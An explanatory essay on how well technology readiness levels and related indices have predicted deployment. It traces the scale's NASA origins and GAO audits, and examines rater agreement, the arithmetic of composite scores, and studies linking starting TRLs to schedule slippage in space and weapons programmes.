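# How well technology readiness indices have predicted deployment

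## What readiness indices measure and what counts as deployment

A readiness index is a scale or score for how close a technology is to being used. Engineers, defence buyers, research funders and investors rely on these indices, mostly to decide what to pay for next. The best known is the set of nine technology readiness levels (TRLs) that NASA developed for spacecraft parts. Another is the hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time on which the research firm Gartner places technologies. Agencies, consultants and academics have since built many more, including composite indices, which merge several ratings into one number.

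How well a readiness score predicts deployment depends on what the score measures and what counts as deployment. People often treat these scores as forecasts, and a minister who hears that a technology is "at level 7" will probably conclude that it is close to deployment.

### The nine levels

The NASA technologist John Mankins wrote the definitions that most later users copied. The second column of the table gives his wording from *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995), slightly shortened. The third column describes an imaginary aircraft radio as it moves up the scale. This example comes from *Best Practices* (1999), an audit of weapons programmes by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A "breadboard" is a rough working assembly, which for the radio means parts fixed to plywood and wired together by hand.

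| TRL | Definition | The radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | – |
| 2 | Technology concept or application formulated | Someone has the idea for a new radio |
| 3 | Analytical and experimental proof of concept | Studies and tests of single elements, such as a circuit, support the idea |
| 4 | Component or breadboard validation in the laboratory | – |
| 5 | Component or breadboard validation in a relevant environment | Hand-built versions of all the basic elements work together |
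| 6 | Model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | A generic model works in a laboratory |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in space | A near-final radio works aboard a stand-in aircraft |
| 8 | Actual system completed and "flight qualified" | The final radio works in the intended cockpit, alongside the other equipment |
| 9 | Actual system "flight proven" in successful missions | The radio works through several test missions |

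Even the two founding documents differ by about one level in the middle of the scale. Mankins assigned level 4 to a laboratory breadboard and wanted something more realistic for level 5, such as a new solar-cell material built into a real array and tested in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight. But the auditors gave their plywood radio a 5.

A readiness level also applies only to one version of a component in one use. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* gives the example of the space shuttle's fuel cells. They were at TRL 9, but a proposal for a major improvement to them would have started at TRL 1.

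### Where the scale came from

Mankins described the origins of NASA's technology readiness scale in an interview for Lab to Market Leadership's *From NASA to Startups*. NASA held a flight readiness review before every launch, and in the late 1960s its research centres adapted the term and began to speak of "technology readiness reviews". After Apollo ended and the agency's budget collapsed, its technologists held workshops to get space technology back on the agenda, where they rated technologies on ten "state of the art" levels. Stan Sadin, at NASA headquarters, combined the two vocabularies and cut the ten levels to six, then seven. NASA dates this first scale to 1974, though its levels were not formally defined until 1989. According to Mankins, the scale was partly meant to help win funding, because technologists could make a better case for rockets, electronics and life support if they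 described them all in one short vocabulary.

Levels 8 and 9 came out of a turf dispute. In the late 1980s, the planners of NASA's flight projects began discussing a readiness scale of their own, which would sit above Sadin's. Mankins, who then ran the exploration technology portfolio, extended the existing scale to nine levels to prevent a second one. He now calls this "a defensive measure", but maintains, reasonably, that one scale was better than two. He put the 1995 paper on the early web himself, though no one at NASA had asked him to.

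Around 1997 the congressional auditors invited him to explain the levels. Their 1999 report linked immature technologies to late and costly weapons, and recommended that the Pentagon adopt TRLs or something similar throughout. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reports that the Pentagon has required them in all new procurement programmes since 2001. The European Space Agency adopted the scale in the mid-2000s, and by 2014 the European Commission was using it to set the boundaries of projects in Horizon 2020, its main research programme, in fields as far from spaceflight as paper-based electronics.

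Héder (2017), in *From NASA to EU*, traced this migration through the policy documents and thinks the scale lost information in the process. NASA's 1989 version set the required level according to the type of part. Electronic circuitry could join a mission at level 5 of the seven, after ground tests in a simulated environment, while a propulsion system needed at least a 6 and preferably a 7. European funders kept the numbers but mostly did without such rules for each field. A "level 6" on its own therefore carries less information in an EU grant application than it did at NASA, where readers knew which kinds of parts a 6 was sufficient for.

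### A record of demonstrations, with no date

Every definition in the table describes something that engineers or scientists have already done. Mankins attached a note on cost to each level but didn't say how long it would take to reach the next one. GAO's *Technology Readiness Levels* currently describes the numbers in a similar way, as expressing maturity "based on demonstrations of capabilities". Mankins evidently saw this gap, since he proposed a second rating in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty (R&D3)* (1998), to be used alongside the TRL, for how difficult the remaining development was expected to be.

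The missing date also matters because a score can become outdated. Héder's example is SHA-1, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a message so that a recipient can detect tampering. It was a proven, working technology, at TRL 9. By 2015, computing had become so cheap that an attacker could defeat it with about $100,000 of rented processing, and SHA-1 became obsolete even though the function itself had not changed. The environment in which software has to work changes much more from one decade to the next than space does. Héder concludes that a TRL for an information technology means very little unless the assessor adds the environment and the date of the assessment.

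Gartner's hype cycle includes a forecast that can be checked. Alongside a technology's position on the curve, Gartner publishes its "years to plateau", an estimate of how long the technology will take to begin mainstream adoption, in bands such as two to five years. An estimate of two to five years made in 2010 would be wrong if mainstream adoption had not begun by the end of 2015. A TRL includes no estimate of timing. Deriving a date from one requires an assumption about how quickly technologies advance from that level, so later events test the score and the assumption together.

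### Three outcomes that get called deployment

A programme manager, an engineer and an economist can mean different things by "deployed". The word can refer to at least three outcomes, and a readiness index could in principle predict one of them well and the others badly.

For the manager, the outcome is delivery on schedule. The usual measure is schedule slippage, which is actual minus planned duration, as a percentage of planned duration. A programme planned to take five years that took eight has slipped by 60%. Slippage depends on the plan as well as the technology, so a slow programme with a generous plan can have zero slippage.

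First operational use is the first time a technology does its intended job for a user outside a trial. One satellite in orbit or one paying customer is enough to count.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the people or organisations that could use it. It has no natural endpoint, so anyone testing a score against it must choose a share, such as a tenth or a half, and say what it is a share of.

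Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to hold a set gap to the vehicle in front, shows that a technology can reach a high readiness level well before it is deployed. GAO traced its development at Ford, which then owned Jaguar. Ford began separate projects on the underlying technologies in about 1993. In 1995 the Jaguar team identified strong demand, and Ford's technologists then combined the projects into a laboratory breadboard, which GAO rated TRL 5. A prototype followed by August 1996 (TRL 7). The technology reached TRL 8 in demonstrator cars by February 1997, when the Jaguar team accepted it for a new model. Jaguar introduced the model in 1999, and GAO recorded no schedule slippage.

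Adaptive cruise control was a clear success by the first two tests, but diffusion took far longer. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), a study by a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator, covers about 80% of the American market. In model year 2015, sixteen years after the Jaguar, carmakers fitted adaptive cruise control to 4.7% of the new vehicles in the study. The share was 46.4% in 2019 and 52.5% in 2020. The technology therefore took about two years to go from TRL 8 to first sale, and about twenty-one more to reach half of new vehicles.

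Even that timeline is short because it counts only new vehicles, and people keep their cars for a long time. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which studies insurance data, finds that a safety feature typically takes decades from its introduction to reach most vehicles on the road. If a forecast says "half of cars" without specifying which cars, the date it comes true could differ by many years depending on whether it counts new cars or all cars on the road.

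The TRL would not have changed during those two decades. Mankins let level 9 cover the last small fixes after launch, "through '30 days' or some related date", so a technology reaches the top of the scale at about the time of its first operational use. TRL 9 therefore cannot predict first use, because the two are nearly the same event; only the lower levels could do that. The scale also cannot record anything that happens afterwards, such as whether the technology ends up in 5% of cars or 95%.

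Official descriptions do not clearly separate readiness from deployment. In NASA's explainer, the levels end in "the full deployment of a product in the marketplace", and the European Commission's research careers site, EURAXESS, presents the scale as a reference point for "readiness for the market uptake". Héder objects that a technology can be proven in its working environment while buyers cannot afford it or prefer a rival. By 1998, for example, Ford engineers had brought a night vision system to TRL 8, a level at which the leading commercial firms in the audit were willing to put a technology into a product. The Jaguar team turned it down because it cost too much.

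Events outside the technology can also speed up diffusion. In model year 2015, automatic emergency braking was on 4.0% of new vehicles, slightly fewer than had adaptive cruise control. By 2023 it was on 94%, compared with 68.2% for adaptive cruise control. PARTS credits much of the braking system's rise to a voluntary 2016 agreement between carmakers, the regulator and an insurers' institute. Both technologies had been in use for years by 2015, so a TRL would not have distinguished them.

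### What a checkable forecast needs

A claim such as "this technology is nearly ready" is hard to prove wrong. A checkable forecast needs an event that outsiders can recognise, a date by which it should happen, and a probability. "There is a 70% chance that carmakers will fit adaptive cruise control to at least half of new US passenger vehicles in model year 2015" has all three, and the event did not happen. People most often leave out the probability. It matters because one miss at 70% proves little, but a forecaster whose 70% claims come true only three times in ten is clearly overconfident.

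HLDI comes close to this standard. In 2024 it published predicted shares of registered vehicles that would have various safety features in 2028, which gives an event and a date. In a 2022 bulletin, it plotted its predicted figures beside the actual ones so that readers could judge the method. Readiness scores rarely come with anything similar, so researchers who want to test them must reconstruct the forecast from old scores and later events. Three statistical problems make this difficult.

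Technology readiness levels (TRLs) form an ordinal scale, so they show the order of the steps but not the size of the gaps between them. *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) reproduces NASA data on how long 19 aeronautical technologies took to complete each step. Runway grooves went from TRL 5 to TRL 6 in 0.2 years. The tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors swivel so that it can take off like a helicopter and cruise like a plane, took 22 years for the same step. Anyone who averages TRLs, or calls a technology at level 6 "two-thirds of the way there", is assuming that the gaps are equal.

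Survivor bias arises when a dataset includes only the technologies that succeeded. Héder uses a hypothetical example to show its possible size. If one in ten of the remaining technologies drops out at each of the eight steps from TRL 1 to TRL 9, only 43% (0.9⁸) reach the end. A researcher who interviews only the surviving teams can estimate fairly well how long success takes, but will find no failures. El-Khoury and Kenley acknowledge that the NASA data have this flaw. Every technology in the data reached TRL 6 or TRL 9, so the data cannot be used to estimate the risk that a programme will end early.

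A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. It is usually the best place to start a forecast, but it depends on which cases count as comparable. PARTS tracked 14 driver-assistance features. Ten were already on some new vehicles in model year 2015, and by 2023 all ten were on more than half of new vehicles, so the base rate for reaching half within eight years is ten out of ten. The other four first appeared after 2015, and none had got beyond about a third of new vehicles. Including them lowers the rate to ten out of fourteen, though they had less time. The list also has survivor bias, because it contains the features that carmakers and the regulator thought worth counting in 2024. Night vision, for example, is not on it. A list drawn up in 1999 from everything then at TRL 8 in the carmakers' laboratories would probably have given a lower rate.

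## How readiness scores are assigned and combined

A few experts normally assign a TRL together by reading test reports, comparing them with the definitions and agreeing on a number. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), written with advice from more than 180 specialists, divides the work into five steps: planning the assessment and choosing a team, listing the technologies to rate, rating them, writing a report, and using the report to make decisions. These steps are good practice, but real assessments can fall well short of them.

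### Choosing what to rate

The programme manager writes the first plan and often recruits the team. GAO recommends three to five experts from outside the programme, such as staff from independent laboratories or retired specialists, and suggests that they sign statements of independence. Small fields may have no suitable independent experts, in which case GAO advises setting up a separate board to check the team's work.

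The team rates only "critical" technologies. A technology is critical if it is both new, or used in a new way, and needed for the system to perform as required within its budget and schedule. The manager usually makes the first list by going through a work breakdown structure, a chart that divides the end product into smaller and smaller parts, and asking two sets of questions about each part. One set is technical, such as whether anyone has modified the technology or whether it will have to work in a different environment. The other is about the programme, such as whether gaps in our understanding of the technology could affect cost, schedule or performance. A technology with at least one "yes" in each set is a candidate for the list, which the team then confirms or changes.

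The list of critical technologies matters as much as the ratings, because a technology that isn't on it gets no TRL and can't hold the programme back. In 2015 the Navy assessed the technologies for its Columbia-class submarines, a $126 billion programme to build 12 boats that carry nuclear missiles. GAO found that the Navy had left several critical technologies off the list, so Congress may not have known the full risk as it committed more money. The nuclear reactor, the power system and the missile compartment were among the technologies that still needed development and testing. The Army made a similar mistake with the Crusader, a new artillery system, leaving some technologies off partly because it had worked with them for years. Listing too many technologies is also a problem, because it draws money away from the ones that need the most work.

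Some companies avoid the choice by rating everything. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed engineers and managers at NASA and six companies, and sorted the problems they described into 15 types. An oil and gas consultant told them that operators in that industry enter every nut and bolt in a spreadsheet, which becomes enormous. Raytheon, a defence company, lists only the critical elements, but its teams have to look for new ones whenever a change to the system's architecture brings in new subsystems or methods.

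### Evidence, rating and review

Before rating anything, the team and the manager should agree on what evidence each level requires. For TRL 6, the team would look for laboratory results from a prototype close to the final version in performance, weight and volume, along with an account of how the test conditions differed from real ones. TRL 7 requires results from a prototype in its real operating environment. GAO advises the team to interview the people who ran the tests and to check that what they tested and where they tested it were realistic enough. If the evidence is thin, the team asks for more, though occasionally it still can't give a rating.

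Readiness scores depend a lot on how people read the definitions, and phrases such as "relevant environment" mean different things in different organisations. A risk manager at the aircraft maker Bombardier described reviews in which one person wanted a specific test and another thought a simulation would be enough. The divisions of Alstom, a power equipment company, used at least three versions of the scale. Some agencies try to reduce the variation with TRL calculators, which turn answers to standard questions into a level. Supporters like the consistency, but critics worry that assessors will tick boxes instead of thinking.

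Incentives can also push ratings upwards. Programme managers are judged on delivering on time and within budget, and GAO relays anecdotal reports that managers and developers have influenced TRLs for the sake of budgets or schedules. It also warns that contractors may be too optimistic, especially before they have won the contract. A manager at John Deere told Olechowski and colleagues that whoever favours a technology "will interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". This can happen without dishonesty. Developers often know a complex technology best, so they sometimes rate their own work.

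The temptation to inflate a score is probably strongest just below a threshold. Before a major US weapons programme can enter full development, an official must certify that its technologies have reached TRL 6 or grant a waiver on national security grounds. Under this rule, a one-point difference can affect whether a programme goes ahead only when it is between 5 and 6. GAO would prefer a threshold of TRL 7.

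After the rating, the manager and senior officials check the report for factual errors and write a formal response. Anyone who disagrees with a rating is supposed to attach evidence. The people in charge then decide whether the programme can move on, and they can sometimes approve it with a technology below the required level. At BP this takes 15 signatures. The experts GAO consulted said that even a careful rating stays useful for only one to six months, depending on how fast the technology is changing.

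### How far raters agree

There is little evidence on whether two teams assessing the same technology would give it the same score. In *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, Townes lists 60 kinds of readiness scale, including ones for football and tropical storms, and concludes that researchers have properly validated few of them, if any. Townes also found no sign that anyone had established the reliability of NASA's scale.

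Townes therefore wrote a more detailed version, with ten levels from 0 to 9, and tested it in a small pilot study, which first appeared as a preprint in November 2025. Townes invited 22 people with experience of assessing technologies, and five took part. Each was asked to rate ten technologies from summaries of one or two pages. Four people rated all ten, and did so again at least two weeks later. The fifth rated only four.

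The raters barely agreed. Townes used the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For the four people who rated everything, the coefficient was −0.14 in the first round and 0.21 in the second, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. A second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, rose from −0.05 to 0.21, still below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

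In the first round, the highest and lowest raw ratings were at least five levels apart for seven of the ten technologies. One technology received ratings of 1, 3, 5 and 8.

Raters agreed with their own earlier ratings more than with each other's, with self-agreement of 0.56 on the first measure and 0.53 on the second. One rater caused much of the remaining inconsistency by moving three technologies five levels between rounds, while another never moved a technology by more than one level. Even without the erratic rater's scores, first-round scores for four technologies were at least five levels apart, so this rater doesn't explain the disagreement between people.

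This is weak evidence about formal assessments. The sample was tiny, the scale wasn't NASA's, and the raters worked alone from short summaries, without test reports. The results probably apply better to quick desk ratings, such as an investor might make from a brochure, than to ratings by a team that has spent weeks on the evidence. Townes thinks more training would help and suggests cutting the scale to five levels. Still, people who use TRLs at work don't seem to expect close agreement either. A BP executive suggested to Olechowski and colleagues that even three people on the same project would rate some of the equipment differently.

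### From many ratings to one number

A large project can have hundreds of TRLs, and its managers often want one number for the whole system. The simplest method is to take the lowest. GAO recommends this for groups of technologies and rules out averaging, so a group with parts at TRL 9, 9 and 2 is at TRL 2.

Engineers call this the "weakest link" method. A director at Raytheon told Olechowski and colleagues that it quickly draws managers' attention to the parts that need resources. But the method doesn't account for how hard those parts are to fix. An engineering manager at BP gave the example of a blowout preventer, the assembly that seals an oil well in an emergency. If it needs new valves that nobody has tested under the sea, the valves are at TRL 3 and so is the whole preventer, which alarms management. Yet engineers could get the valves to TRL 5 with little effort by putting them in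 a pressure chamber.

Another approach is to average the TRLs, giving expensive parts more weight:

weighted TRL = Σ(costᵢ × TRLᵢ) / Σ costᵢ

Here *i* runs over the parts of the system. Researchers have used such averages to model cost growth and delays in space programmes. El-Khoury and Kenley object that a part's cost doesn't necessarily reflect its importance. Suppose a satellite has $95 million of proven equipment at TRL 9 and a $5 million valve at TRL 3. Its cost-weighted TRL is 8.7, even if it can't fly without the valve.

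Neither method measures whether the parts work together. A technology manager at BP with 18 years in the industry said that many of the big mistakes they had seen came from poorly managed interfaces between parts. In 2006, Brian Sauser and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed the System Readiness Level (SRL), which adds an integration readiness level (IRL) for each connection between two technologies. At IRL 3, engineers have designed the connection in detail. At IRL 4, they have shown in a laboratory that the connected parts work together, and at IRL 9, the connection has worked in real missions.

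In the standard calculation, an analyst first divides every TRL and IRL by 9, so that they run from 0 to 1. Each technology then gets its own score:

SRLᵢ = (1/mᵢ) × Σⱼ(IRLᵢⱼ × TRLⱼ)

The sum covers technology *i* itself and every technology connected to it, and mᵢ is the number of terms in that sum. A technology's integration with itself counts as 1. The SRL of the whole system is the average of these scores.

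A system might connect a proven sensor at TRL 9 to a prototype computer at TRL 6, with the connection existing only as a detailed design (IRL 3). The sensor scores (1 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.67)/2, or 0.61. The computer scores 0.50, so the system's SRL is about 0.56. If the connection were fully proven, the SRL would rise to 0.83, which is the average TRL of 7.5 divided by 9.

The SRL's critics accept that integration matters but doubt the arithmetic. According to Olechowski and colleagues, Jimenez and Mavris question whether the integration scale applies generally and whether it is independent of the TRL, since a technology that doesn't fit its surroundings is arguably not ready. Because the SRL multiplies the two scores, a technology at TRL 3 with an IRL 6 connection also adds as much to its neighbour's score as one at TRL 6 with an IRL 3 connection, though the work left to do would be very different.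 John Deere's systems engineers tried the SRL on one project and gave it up because, as one of them put it, "We started working on the math and it didn't work."

Mankins proposed a different kind of composite in 2002. His Integrated Technology Index measures the work that remains:

ITI = Σ(ΔTRL × R&D3 × TNV) / n

ΔTRL is the number of levels a technology still has to advance, and R&D3 is the difficulty rating Mankins proposed in 1998. The technology need value (TNV) weights each technology by how much the programme needs it, and *n* is the number of technologies. A high ITI therefore indicates greater technical risk.

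The ITI has an advantage over an average TRL because it includes the difficulty of the remaining work. But it counts an advance from TRL 1 to TRL 4 the same as one from TRL 6 to TRL 9 if the other two ratings match. El-Khoury and Kenley point out that the formula misuses the scale twice, by subtracting TRLs and then averaging the results.

### How an average can reverse a ranking

Both operations need equal gaps between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. Letters can't be averaged, yet El-Khoury and Kenley note that they could replace the numbers 1 to 9 without any loss of information.

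Edmund Conrow, a specialist in risk management, tried to estimate the missing distances in 2009. Nine levels make 36 possible pairs, and he asked experts to compare the maturity of the two levels in each pair. He combined their answers using the analytic hierarchy process, a method that turns many pairwise comparisons into a single set of values. Conrow then scaled the values so that TRL 9 was worth 9 and fitted a curve to them:

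adjusted TRL = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

The curve gives the following values. TRL 9 comes out slightly above 9 because the fit isn't exact.

| TRL | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted value | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 1.85 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 6.49 | 9.09 |

On this curve, the step from TRL 8 to TRL 9 is 31 times as large as the step from TRL 1 to TRL 2. A technology at TRL 6 is about a third of the way to the top value, rather than two-thirds, and one at TRL 7 is about halfway.

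That can change which of two systems looks more ready. For example, system A might have two proven parts and one that is barely more than an idea, while all three parts of system B are working prototypes.

| Method | System A (9, 9, 2) | System B (7, 7, 7) | More ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average TRL | 6.67 | 7.00 | B |
| Average adjusted value | 6.21 | 4.46 | A |
| Median TRL | 9 | 7 | A |
| Lowest TRL | 2 | 7 | B |

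B has the higher ordinary average, but A leads by a wide margin under Conrow's adjustment because its two parts at TRL 9 then score about twice as high as any part of B. The ranking changes only because the two averages are based on different assumptions about the distances between levels.

The median and the lowest TRL depend only on the order of the levels, so changing the spacing between levels can't change which system ranks higher on either measure. But the two measures still give different rankings, so avoiding averages doesn't settle which system is ahead. That depends on what the parts do. A is surely further from use than B if it can't work without its TRL 2 part, but it may be nearly finished if that part is optional or the team has a proven substitute.

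Some rankings by average TRL stay the same however the levels are spaced. If two systems have the same number of parts, an analyst can list each system's TRLs from highest to lowest and compare them position by position. If one system is at least as high in every position and higher in at least one, its average will always be higher. For example, parts at 8, 7 and 6 always have a higher average than parts at 7, 7 and 5. The ranking can change only when each system is ahead in at least one position, as A and B are.

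Conrow's values replace an arbitrary assumption about the distances between TRLs with an informed one, but El-Khoury and Kenley doubt that this solves the problem. They note that expert judgements are imprecise, particularly about a word as vague as "maturity", but their main objection is that it's unclear what an expert would mean by saying that TRL 9 is 2.5 times as mature as TRL 6. Maturity has several dimensions, and they argue that a recalibration should use one that people can measure, such as the odds of meeting a schedule or the risk of a cost overrun.

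The choice of dimension could matter a great deal. In the NASA data that El-Khoury and Kenley reproduce, the median time from TRL 1 to TRL 2 was one year across 19 technologies, and the median from TRL 8 to TRL 9 was also one year across the 12 that got that far. A scale based on typical development time would therefore make the first and last steps about equal, whereas Conrow's experts gave them very different sizes. The experts were judging maturity, not time, so the difference doesn't mean they were wrong, but it does suggest that Conrow's values would be a poor basis for estimating dates.

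El-Khoury and Kenley do think the recalibration reflects a real tendency for the distances between levels to grow towards the top of the scale, and they prefer it to the raw numbers in statistical models. They also suggest treating each TRL as a separate category, so that the data determine how much each step matters. This requires more data, because the analyst has to estimate an effect for each level instead of a single slope.

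### The case for using the scores anyway

El-Khoury and Kenley accept that calculations with TRLs aren't necessarily misleading, especially when the levels cover only a small part of the scale, as long as someone tests whether the results carry useful information. They suggest the SRL as an alternative to averaging when a manager needs one number for a system. This is odd, since they also describe the SRL as a weighted sum of TRLs and complain that it ignores how critical each part is.

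GAO reports that several development programmes have used the SRL method successfully, though the method has a much shorter track record than ordinary assessments. GAO also considers that repeating the calculation throughout a programme can help managers find problems early.

A composite score is probably best used to track one system over time. If some parts of a system move up and none move down, its average will rise on any version of the scale, so the direction of change is meaningful even though the size isn't. A manager has good reason to ask why a score hasn't moved for a year, but much less reason to cancel one system because another scored 0.3 higher, or to assume that a system halfway up the scale will take as long to finish as it took to get that far.

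A NASA technologist told Olechowski and colleagues that everybody wants to use a system-level score but nobody has come up with a useful one yet. Most of the organisations they studied kept their TRLs in spreadsheets, and an engineer at Bombardier said that colleagues there generate lists of TRLs and then "pretty much use them listlessly". The most sophisticated display they found was a bar chart for a BP project with more than 500 rated components. It showed the number of components at each TRL, divided into low, medium and high development difficulty. With a chart like that, managers could distinguish an untested valve that needs a week in a pressure chamber from one that needs a new design, even if both were at TRL 3.

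## Readiness levels and delays in space and weapons programmes

Most attempts to test TRLs against later events have looked at delay. Researchers compare the TRL of a programme's technologies at the start with how far the programme overran its schedule. El-Khoury and Kenley give a good reason to expect a link. A technology at TRL 2 can still run into trouble at every step up to TRL 9, while one at TRL 6 has only three steps left. It's less obvious how well a planner can predict a single programme's delay from its starting TRL.

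### GAO's four products

When GAO urged the Pentagon to adopt TRLs in 1999, its evidence included case studies of two weapons and two commercial products. The table shows the TRLs of their new technologies at the start of product development, as GAO reprinted them in its 2020 guide.

| Product | Starting TRLs | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 101% | 120% |
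| Brilliant anti-armor submunition | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8, 8 | None | None |

The Comanche's engine and rotor were at TRL 5, but its infrared sensor, helmet display and avionics were only at TRL 3. The least mature part of the submunition, a small weapon for finding and destroying tanks, was the sensor for detecting them by sound.

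The products with mature technologies did much better, but four cases are weak evidence. Even if maturity had no effect, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two late products were also the two least mature. Both late products were also weapons, while the two that arrived on time were commercial, so some of the difference may come from how armies and companies buy things. GAO warns that the Comanche was delayed for many reasons, including changes to its scope, funding and pace. Although the submunition had lower TRLs than the Comanche, its delay was about half as long.

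The comparison also depends on when a programme is counted as starting. Ford had spent about four years on adaptive cruise control when the Jaguar team accepted it at TRL 8, and none of that time counts towards the car's schedule. A company that finishes its research before starting a product programme will usually keep closer to the programme's schedule, but it won't necessarily deliver the product sooner. GAO's advice is still sensible for a buyer, because a delay costs much less before the buyer has committed to a factory and a delivery date.

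### Twenty-eight NASA programmes

The best-known statistical study, *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007), examines schedule slippage in 28 NASA programmes. Tzesan Lee and Dale Thomas had earlier used data on the same programmes to model cost growth, and had given each programme a cost-weighted average TRL. The data for the 2007 study included each programme's starting TRL, planned duration and final duration.

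They rounded every average down, so a programme averaging 4.62 scored 4. They argued that the least mature of the expensive parts delay everything else. The rounded score still has the usual faults of an averaged TRL.

Average slippage fell at every step up the scale:

| Starting TRL | Average slippage | Fitted average | Fitted worst case | Average outcome of a five-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
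| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% | 8.9 years |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% | 7.9 years |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% | 6.0 years |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% | 6.0 years |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% | 5.4 years |

The last column applies the observed averages to an imaginary five-year plan. The fitted averages come from this curve, which gives slippage as a fraction:

average slippage = 8.29 × exp(−0.56 × TRL)

Each extra technology readiness level (TRL) cuts the predicted slippage by about 43%, since exp(−0.56) is 0.57. Dubos and colleagues chose an exponential curve so that predicted slippage would fall as TRL rose, by less at each step. They reasonably rejected more flexible curves because they had data on so few programmes.

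The observed averages fall unevenly, though, dropping 37 percentage points between TRL 5 and TRL 6 but only one point between TRL 6 and TRL 7. That looks more like a threshold than a smooth curve, which would fit GAO's advice to keep technologies below TRL 6 or 7 out of new programmes, advice that Dubos and colleagues endorse. But there were fewer than six programmes per level on average, so one unusual programme could have created the drop.

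The spread within each level matters as much as the average. Dubos and colleagues fitted a second curve to the worst programme at each level:

worst slippage = 20.47 × exp(−0.57 × TRL)

This is about two and a half times the average curve. But every level also had at least one programme that finished almost exactly on time. The authors hadn't expected this at TRLs 4 and 5, and guessed that those programmes had built a lot of spare time into their plans, but had no data to check. So a five-year plan that began at TRL 4 might have taken anywhere from five years to more than fifteen, compared with five to about six years for one that began at TRL 8.

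### Why the curve fits so well

Dubos and colleagues report an R² of 0.94 for the average curve. R² is the share of the variation in a set of outcomes that a model accounts for. The curve was fitted to five averages rather than to 28 programmes, so the 0.94 does not mean that TRLs explain nearly all of the variation in delay among NASA's programmes. The usual formula gives an R² of about 0.93 from the five observed and five fitted averages in the table, without data on any individual programme.

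Averaging removes most of what makes individual programmes hard to forecast. Suppose six programmes started at TRL 4 and slipped by 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 140% and 208%. Their average is 78%, and a curve that passes through 78% fits that level perfectly, even though it misses every programme by at least 18 percentage points. A curve with two adjustable numbers can also easily fit five steadily falling averages. Dubos and colleagues advise caution about the 0.94 because the sample is small, and they describe it as explaining the *mean* slippage, a word that people can easily drop when they quote the figure.

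Edmund Conrow, the risk specialist who tried to estimate the distances between TRLs, disputed these results. El-Khoury and Kenley report that his own regression of schedule change, using Lee and Thomas's data, gave an R² of 0.26. By that figure, starting TRLs explain about a quarter of the variation in delay. Knowing the TRL would reduce the typical forecast error by only about 14%, compared with predicting the average delay for every programme.

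Conrow also repeated the calculations of Dubos and colleagues with an adjustment for the small number of data points, and obtained R² values of 0.52 and 0.02. The original paper has two fits, one for the average (R² of 0.94) and one for the worst case (0.83), but El-Khoury and Kenley don't say whether Conrow's values correspond to them in that order. The adjustment alone can't explain the change. For five points and one predictor, the standard formula would lower 0.94 only to 0.92, and 0.83 to 0.77. Conrow must have changed something else, perhaps by going back to the individual programmes. The 0.26 is the safer figure to use because we know what he was predicting and from which data.

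An R² of 0.26 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which is respectable for a single number that a few experts can agree on in a meeting. El-Khoury and Kenley, who know Conrow's objections well, conclude that TRLs measure risk only partially but have a useful relationship to cost and schedule. They expect a TRL to be better at predicting whether a programme will overrun than by how much, since it carries little information about the consequences if the next step fails.

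I think that is roughly what the NASA data support.

A starting TRL of 4 or 5 is a good reason to doubt a planned delivery date, but planners can't reliably use it to set a new one.

### Adding a margin to the plan

Dubos and colleagues proposed that managers choose an acceptable risk of lateness and then add enough time to the plan to stay within it, rather than replace one date with another.

At TRL 6, for example, the curves show average slippage of 29% and a worst case of 67%. The best case is about zero, so the range is 67 points, which the authors divide by 4 to estimate a standard deviation of 17 points. They then assume that slippage is normally distributed, so a fifth of values lie more than 0.84 standard deviations above the average. A manager who will accept a 20% risk of being late therefore needs a margin of 29% + (0.84 × 17%), or 43%, which extends a five-year plan to about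 seven years and two months. At TRL 4, the same calculation gives a margin of about 132%, which extends the same plan to more than eleven and a half years.

These margins are probably too small. Dividing the range by 4 works for larger samples, but six values drawn from a normal distribution cover only about 2.5 standard deviations on average. Dividing by 2.5 instead would raise the margin at TRL 6 from 43% to about 51%. Dubos and colleagues also used the normal distribution for convenience, saying they had too little data to work out the real one and that the method would work equally well with another.

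A bigger limitation is that the curves were built from finished programmes and not tested on new ones. The data also have survivor bias, because cancelled programmes have no final duration, so they may understate the risk of a low TRL.

### Weapons programmes on a five-year deadline

The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" has since provided something close to a natural test. It is a fast route for programmes that should produce a working prototype or start delivering equipment within five years. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, some at TRL 3 or 4. GAO counts TRL 6 or below as immature, except for satellites, where it accepts a 6 because testing in space is difficult.

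Many of these programmes have struggled. GAO singles out eight programmes now on the route, seven of which still have immature technologies. Two hypersonic weapons, Conventional Prompt Strike and the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, have delayed leaving the route by at least a year. A project to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber has moved to the ordinary route and is expected to take another seven years, for a total of 14. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, started with its critical technologies at TRL 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

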